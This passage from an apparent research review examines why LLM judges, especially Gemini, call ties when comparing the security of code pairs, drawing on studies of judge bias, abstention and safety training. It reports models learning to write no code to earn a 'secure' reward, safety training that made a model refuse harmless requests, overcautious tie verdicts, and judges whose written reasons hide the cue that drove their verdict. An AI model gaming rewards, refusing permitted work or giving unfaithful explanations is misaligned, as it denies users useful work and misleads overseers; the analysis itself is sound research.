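All five models were less neutral as pairwise judges than when they answered directly. The results were more mixed when the models scored each answer separately. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the judges paid more attention to the quality of an answer's reasoning and presentation than to its position. A judge can therefore pick a winner without taking a view on the question.

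In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side when the instructions didn't mention a neutral option. The 2024 prompt mentioned no neutral option and asked for a winner, so a mild preference for balance should have had little effect, and Gemini would have needed a strong one to produce ties.

The team also replaced the written answers with single words such as "yes" and "no". GPT-4o then gave both sides very low scores, and its judgments became extremely neutral because both answers looked poor. Gemini may have tied some pairs for a similar reason when it decided that both programs were insecure, though the ties in the experiment had nothing to do with safety.

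Radharapu and colleagues tested no Google models and no questions about code. Their results make it less likely that training for neutral conversation automatically produces ties, but don't rule it out for Gemini.

### Judges asked which answer is safer

If the subject of safety made judges hold back, they should call many ties when asked which of two answers is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this kind of judgment in *Safer or Luckier?*, although they were studying whether superficial wording misleads judges. They used 11 models from five families and answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and abusive language.

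One test paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology for being unable to respond. The copy was otherwise unchanged, so any harmful content was still there. The judge could name the safer answer or call a tie, and a tie was correct.

Most judges picked a winner instead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report a net preference, which is the percentage of pairs where the judge chose the apologetic copy minus the percentage where it chose the original.

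| Judge | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 |
| Mistral Large | 39 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

A net preference of 97 means GPT-4 Turbo picked a winner in at least 97% of pairs. A figure near zero is ambiguous because it could come from ties or from equal numbers of opposite choices. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report that Command R Plus, as a judge, detected the ties almost perfectly.

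Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that the judges relied on such associations more than on an understanding of safety. If the judges learned the association between apologies and safety from safety training, that training made them too decisive, but the experiment doesn't show where they learned it.

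The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The apology apparently influenced verdicts mainly when the answers differed in little else. Secure–vulnerable pairs are also nearly identical, so this result suggests that close similarity doesn't necessarily lead to ties. However, the experiment included no Google models, and a judge may treat a line of code differently from an apology.

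### The same model before and after safety training

Comparing one model before and after safety training avoids many of the problems of comparing models from different companies. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *PurpCode*, though not for pairwise verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model that could already follow instructions, to refuse to help with cyberattacks and to write secure code.

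Their method first trains the model on examples that work through the relevant safety rules before answering, then on a larger set of tasks where automatic checks reward good answers. The team also applied two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, to the same starting model. The table gives the percentage of good results on four tests.

| Test | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
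| Wrote secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Answered harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
| Answered other harmless requests that sound harmful | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 96.8 |
| Answered basic security questions | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

SafeCoder and PurpCode did equally well at making the model write secure code on this test. But SafeCoder made the model less willing to answer harmless requests that resembled cyberattacks, so that it answered only about a quarter of them, while PurpCode made it more willing than before. Safety training can therefore make a model more or less cautious, so the fact that Google trained Gemini for safety is little evidence of whether the training made it hedge.

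Even the SafeCoder version answered basic security questions almost as often as before. Asking which of two programs is safer is more like asking one of those questions than requesting attack code, so a model could become far too ready to refuse requests and still be willing to judge code. But the test checked only whether the model gave an appropriate answer, so a reply that both programs carry risks might have passed.

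The training process itself shows how evasive answers can arise. At first, the reward for a coding task was 1 if the checks found no flaw and 0 if they found one. The models then learned that writing no code at all is always "secure". Liu, Diwan and colleagues changed the rule so that secure code earned 1, a refusal earned 0.8 and vulnerable code earned 0. If $p$ is the probability that the model's code will pass the checks, the expected rewards are

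$$E[\text{write code}] = p, \qquad E[\text{refuse}] = 0.8.$$

On those tasks alone, refusing still has a higher expected reward than answering whenever $p$ is below 0.8. Other training tasks discouraged refusal by rewarding useful answers to harmless requests, which may be why the finished model didn't refuse too much.

Training could favor ties in the same way. A judge that calls a tie never recommends the vulnerable program, so a reward that penalized only harmful advice would give every tie the top score. An uninformative verdict would score much lower under a reward that also counts helpfulness, such as OpenAI's product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. Google's reports don't give the exact rewards for Gemini 1.5 or Gemma 2. *Gemma 2* says only that the team chose its training mix to improve helpfulness while reducing harm and hallucinations.

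Gemma 2 is available both before and after fine-tuning, but comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of safety training. Fine-tuning trained the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions, hedge about uncertain facts and avoid harmful content. If only the fine-tuned version called ties, any part of that training could be the cause.

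## When is a tie the right verdict, and can it be told from a failure to reason?

A tie on a security comparison is sound if the evidence gives no reason to prefer either program. Few of the 2024 pairs seem to qualify, because one program in each pair contained a risky pattern that the other lacked. But some of the ties may have been defensible, because a static analyzer cannot fully establish that a program is "secure" or "vulnerable", as the labels state. Published methods for interpreting ties can identify some unsound ones, but none can show from the verdict alone that a judge was being careful.

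### Code that leaves the question open

A piece of code often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) took 300 functions labelled vulnerable from three popular research collections. Two security researchers studied each function along with the change meant to fix it. They found that only 151 were vulnerable, and that none of those 151 could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone.

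One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program crashes if that number is zero, but the function doesn't show whether the rest of the program already rules out zero. Most of the other cases also depended on what values could reach the function or what another function would return.

A judge that sees only this function has good reason not to call it either vulnerable or safe. It has much less reason to call a tie if it also sees a version that checks for zero, because the checked version is safer if zero can arrive and no worse if it can't. More generally, let $L(P, c)$ be the harm that program $P$ allows in context $c$, meaning everything around the code. The repaired program $R$ is a better choice than the vulnerable program $V$ if

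$$L(R, c) \le L(V, c) \quad \text{for every possible } c,$$

and if the harm is strictly smaller in at least one context that could occur. The judge doesn't need to know which context is the real one.

Missing context therefore justifies a tie between two programs less often than it justifies declining to judge a single program. It does justify a tie if each program would be safer than the other in some contexts and the code doesn't show which context applies. A tie is also sound if the judge can see that the context removes the flaw, for example because an earlier line converts the visitor's text to a whole number.

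*VulValidate* (2026) also suggests that a function's code alone may not be enough to determine its label. Ignoring comments and spacing, 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable (about 10%) also appeared with a non-vulnerable label. Either some of those labels are wrong or the right label depends on the surrounding code.

These findings come from large software projects, where functions depend heavily on one another. The 2024 pairs were shorter Python samples, and many contained an obviously risky call. Liu and colleagues list their focus on self-contained snippets as a limitation, since real code often relies on the rest of a project and on outside libraries, but they don't estimate how many of the 207 security pairs needed such context.

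### Two insecure programs

The question in the 2024 prompt was which program better met the security criterion. "Both programs are insecure" doesn't answer it, even if true, because one program can still be better than the other.

An experiment with human experts shows how the two questions differ. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two software engineering experts to label the same 50 Python programs as secure or not secure. The experts agreed on only 33. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other labeled 17, and the first was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements.

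The two experts seem to have differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. That matters a lot when someone labels a single program, but it should matter much less when they compare two, because a strict expert and a lenient one can agree on which is worse. A judge that calls a tie because both programs fall short of a strict standard has graded each program separately instead of comparing them.

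A shared flaw can still make a tie reasonable if it is so serious that the other flaw hardly adds to the danger. Suppose that an attacker can exploit a flaw in both programs with probability $q$, and a further flaw in only one of them with probability $p$. If the two flaws are independent and equally damaging, the difference in risk between the programs is

$$\bigl[1 - (1-q)(1-p)\bigr] - q = p(1-q).$$

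In an invented example with $p = 0.5$, the difference is 45 percentage points if the shared flaw is hard to exploit ($q = 0.1$), but one point if an attack on it is almost certain to succeed ($q = 0.98$). When both programs let any visitor run any command, for instance, it hardly matters which of them also uses an outdated fingerprint method.

A tie based on a shared flaw is sound only if both programs have the flaw. In the `os.popen` case, Gemini 1.5 Pro declared a tie because it attributed to both programs a flaw that only one had.

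### Differences that don't matter in use

Some flaws are harmless in the setting where the code runs. SHA-1's weakness matters if an attacker could gain from making two inputs with the same fingerprint. If a program uses fingerprints only to notice accidental copying errors, there is no attacker, and SHA-1 works as well as SHA-256. A tie on the SHA-1 pair would have been defensible if the judge had been shown such a use, but Gemini gave a different reason.

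Lunghi and colleagues estimated how often flagged code is harmless. They had three models write Python programs for tasks chosen because the resulting code tends to set off static analyzers. A language-model judge called a program secure if it had no vulnerability that anyone could exploit in the context of the task. By that standard, 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analyzers had flagged were safe, depending on which model wrote them.

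The 2024 samples were also in the benchmark because analyzers had flagged them. If the same share of them were harmless, the supposedly vulnerable program would be safe in use in about 80 to 108 of the 207 pairs, and a verdict of "equally safe" would often be defensible. This is a rough estimate, because the programs and analyzers were different. Gemini's two published ties also don't fit this explanation, because the model called both programs vulnerable rather than safe.

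How much a small difference matters depends on what the verdict is for. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistent verdicts on closely matched candidates do little harm when researchers combine many comparisons into a ranking, because the clearly unequal pairs largely determine the order. Ties on close pairs presumably do little harm there too. They matter more when a developer has just two candidate repairs and needs one of them. A static analyzer's label doesn't help distinguish close pairs from clearly unequal ones, because it doesn't indicate the size of the gap.

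### What the 2024 labels certify

A clean report from a static analyzer means that the analyzer didn't find any of the patterns it checks for. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that analyzers are good at spotting dangerous code that is present, such as a call to `eval` on a visitor's text, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. Some flaws also depend on conditions that arise only when the program runs. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) examines such flaws in Python code that passes static analysis but fails when attacked.

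On one set of 140 Python tasks, Lunghi and colleagues found that 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. Two common analyzers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs.

Analyzers can also match people's verdicts in total while disagreeing with them case by case. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers rated 61% of a set of programs secure and Semgrep passed 60%. Yet the two agreed on only 65% of the individual programs. With those overall rates, random verdicts would agree about

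$$0.60 \times 0.61 + 0.40 \times 0.39 \approx 52\%$$

of the time. CodeQL, a more elaborate analyzer, agreed with the reviewers on 61%, against about 57% expected by chance. Even the human labels were narrow, since the reviewers checked each program for one particular weakness and did not look for others.

The secure half of each 2024 pair was a GPT-4o repair that the analyzers no longer flagged. When Lunghi and colleagues had analyzers guide a model's code in this way, the share of programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on tasks chosen to set off analyzers. But the share that worked and were actually secure rose significantly in only two.

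Part of the shortfall came from repairs that broke the program. On another set of tasks, the instructions required a server to accept connections from outside, and one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in their prompt to put the task first.

Liu and colleagues don't report testing whether GPT-4o's repaired programs still worked. They prompted the judge to choose the program that better met the criterion "while following" the task description. If a repair had broken its program, a judge would have had some reason to hesitate.

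All this casts more doubt on the label "secure" than on the ranking of the two programs. The repaired program is still the better one if the flagged pattern was a real danger and the repair added no new danger, however many other flaws the two programs share. The strongest judges of 2024 agreed with nearly all the labels, which suggests that few pairs are labeled backwards. That agreement isn't independent evidence, though, because models and analyzers may both flag a call such as `eval` even where it is harmless.

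### Comparing a judge's ties with people's

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (September 2026) has the most developed method for interpreting ties. It first uses people's verdicts to establish whether a pair of answers is equivalent, is borderline, or has a real gap because one answer leaves out a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs in the main real-gap set, and in 1 of the 100 borderline pairs.

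The judges compared these answers under prompts that told them, with increasing strictness, to ignore citations and other signs of careful sourcing. People called the borderline pairs ties 96% of the time, and the three commercial judges did so 96% to 100% of the time under the moderately strict prompts. A judge that called every pair a tie would have matched the people just as well, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* treats the agreement as support for the ties being justified, but not as proof.

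People called ties on 9% of the real-gap pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties on 42% and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%. Each judge agreed with people on only about five ties. Random ties at the same rates would have matched on about four pairs for Claude and three for DeepSeek, so the judges' ties were not concentrated where people found the choice hard.

The judges could tell many of these answers apart when the prompt was different. Between the mildest prompt and the strictest, GPT-5.5's rate of choosing the better answer fell by 98 percentage points, to 2%, on the same pairs. The judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. Instructions can therefore produce a tie even when the model can distinguish the answers. The 2024 prompt called for a winner and didn't encourage ties, so it can't have had this effect on Gemini.

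Applying the method to the 2024 pairs would require people who can reliably tell the programs apart. The hired developers rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure. If their verdicts were the standard, most of the pairs would count as equivalent or borderline and Gemini's frequent ties would look well judged, whereas the analyzers' labels would make every tie a failure to see a real gap. Security specialists' verdicts would be a better standard than either, but nobody appears to have published any for these pairs.

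The developers' ties also don't show that the programs were equal. Lee makes this point about votes on chatbots, where failing to find a winner often means only that there were too few votes. If people prefer one option at a rate of $0.5 + \delta$, researchers who want a 90% chance of detecting the preference need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes that name a winner. For a preference of 56%, that is about 731 votes. Each 2024 security pair had three. More votes would not have solved the problem if the developers lacked the knowledge to see the flaw, since a thousand people can all miss the same thing.

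### Three ways to score the same verdicts

Without reliable human labels, researchers can still check how accurate a judge is when it names a winner. The idea is that a judge that ties where it would otherwise make mistakes should make few mistakes elsewhere. With $r$, $u$ and $w$ again standing for the numbers of right, undecided and wrong verdicts, out of $N$ pairs, a judge's score depends on which of these rules the researcher uses:

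$$\text{half credit} = \frac{r + u/2}{N}, \qquad \text{ties count as wrong} = \frac{r}{N}, \qquad \text{decided pairs only} = \frac{r}{r+w}.$$

The table applies them to the 2024 security pairs, using the counts given earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Half credit | Ties count as wrong | Decided pairs only | Share of pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 | 44.0 | 96.8 | 45.4 |
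| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 69.1 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 5.3 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 |

Mistral-7B scores higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro if ties earn half credit or count as wrong, but Gemini scores much higher if only decided pairs count. Counting only decided pairs also puts Gemma-2-9B ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Gemma decided only 11 pairs. Accuracy on decided pairs therefore means little without the share of pairs that the judge decided.

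The choice of rule is partly a choice about how bad a wrong verdict is. Since $u = N - r - w$, the half-credit score can also be written as

$$\frac{r + u/2}{N} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2N}.$$

So half credit ranks judges by right verdicts minus wrong ones, and each wrong verdict cancels one right verdict. If ties count as wrong, a mistake costs no more than a tie. A user who thinks that a wrong verdict does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good would instead rank judges by $r - cw$. For Gemini that is $91 - 3c$, and for Mistral-7B it is $143 - 25c$. The two are equal when

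$$c = \frac{143 - 91}{25 - 3} \approx 2.4.$$

Above that value, Gemini is the more useful of the two. Harm that high is plausible in security, where a wrong verdict may put vulnerable code into use, while a tie may prompt somebody to look again. But Gemini's ties still aren't a good policy compared with what other models could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 203 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones, is more useful than Gemini unless a wrong verdict is more than 112 times as harmful as a right one is useful.

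### Careful abstention or excessive caution

Gemini's 96.8% accuracy on the pairs it decided could come from either a careful judge or an excessively cautious one. If forced to pick a winner on the 113 pairs that Gemini left undecided, a careful judge would be right about half the time, because it had tied only where it couldn't tell the programs apart. Its score on all 207 pairs would be about 71%. An excessively cautious judge could tell the programs apart all along, so it might be right as often as on the other pairs and score about 97% overall.

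Both judges would have named the same 94 winners and made the same three mistakes. Choices on the other 113 pairs would show which kind of judge Gemini is, but there are none. Half credit for ties gives both judges 71.3%, which is right for the careful judge but far too low for the other.

Research on abstention does have that evidence for some other judges. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a rule for when to accept a judge's verdict and when to discard it. The judge sees each pair in both orders. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities it gives to the same answer in the two orders, their average is $\bar{p}$, and the uncertainty of the verdict is

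$$s = -\bar{p} \ln \bar{p} - (1 - \bar{p}) \ln (1 - \bar{p}).$$

This uncertainty is largest when $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. A judge that gives an answer a probability of 95% when it comes first and 5% when it comes second is very confident each time, but the average is 50%, so the rule treats the verdict as maximally uncertain. The rule accepts only verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold. Badshah and colleagues set the threshold using pairs whose correct answers they know, so that the expected share of errors among accepted verdicts stays under a chosen limit.

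On a set of chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong about 24.5% of the time when it had to decide every pair. With a limit of 10%, the rule accepted its verdict on 54.3% of pairs, and 9.8% of those verdicts were wrong. The model would therefore have been wrong on roughly 40% of the pairs the rule set aside. This is careful abstention, since the discarded verdicts were not much better than guesses.

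A weak judge may have to abstain almost all the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of Gemma-2-9B, the rule accepted 24.6% of verdicts with a limit of 10% and only 1.8% with a limit of 5%. So Gemma's 11 verdicts out of 207, all of them right, don't prove that it was too cautious. If it could recognise only a few of the flaws, that was a good record. Its high score after further training suggests that it could already recognise more, unless the training taught it to.

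Careful abstention differs slightly from a sound hedge. Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had called ties, so each remaining pair had a preferred answer, and abstaining meant only that the judge was likely to get it wrong. A judge that can't read a piece of code is right to abstain, but someone who can read it may still find the answer there. By that standard, even the careful version of Gemini would have had few sound hedges among its 113 ties, because other judges of the same year found the answer in the same text.

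A named winner doesn't prove that a judge reasoned its way there either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times, with some randomness in their output. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Some of the verdicts that named a winner in the 2024 study may also have been close calls.

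### What the written reasons can show

The 2024 judges had to write feedback before their verdict, and a reader can check that feedback against the code. If the verdict depends on a false claim in the feedback, the argument for the tie is unsound, whatever caused the tie. The `os.popen` tie fails this check, but the SHA-1 tie is harder to classify, because its fault was an omission.

Sensible reasons are weaker evidence, because they may not be what produced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judges, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, for instance dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts, and checked whether the verdicts changed and whether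 the judges' reasons mentioned the dates.

On the factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points and how often Gemini 2.0 Flash did by 13 points, but neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates. Gemma 3's verdicts shifted by 37 points, and 46% of its reasons mentioned the dates. On the creative texts, Gemma 3's verdicts shifted by 31 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points, the largest shift overall, but neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates.

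Someone who read only the reasons would have concluded that most of these judges ignored the dates. If an inclination towards caution influenced the 2024 verdicts, the feedback might not have mentioned it either. But the experiment didn't involve code or ties, and its output format put the choice before the reason. The 2024 prompt asked for the feedback first, so the feedback could influence the verdict.

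Even then, it is unclear whether Gemini's false claim about the second program led it to call a tie, or an inclination to call a tie led it to find fault with both programs. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal (2026) calls the general problem rationalization bias, where a judge's verdict and explanation both follow an irrelevant cue instead of the text. One remedy Tapwal examines makes the judge commit to its evidence first, then score the candidates, then rank them.

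### Stated confidence

A judge's stated confidence does little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, at least with some older models. Badshah and colleagues had four models from 2024 state their confidence in each verdict as a number. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Across three sets of comparisons, this was between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

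The stated confidence levels could still look reasonable on average. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence correctly states its overall accuracy, but its reports don't help anyone find its mistakes.

The probability that the same models assigned to the letter of their chosen answer was more informative, with scores from 0.66 to 0.80. Averaging the probabilities over both orders raised the scores slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.82. Only researchers with suitable access to the model can see these probabilities, and relying on them still leaves many mistakes undetected.

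Yu and colleagues were more pessimistic about such probabilities. In their tests of small models on search results, the average probability was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, for example 0.979 and 0.963 for Gemma 3 4B. The two findings may be compatible, because small differences in probability can still help to rank the verdicts even when both averages are close to 1.
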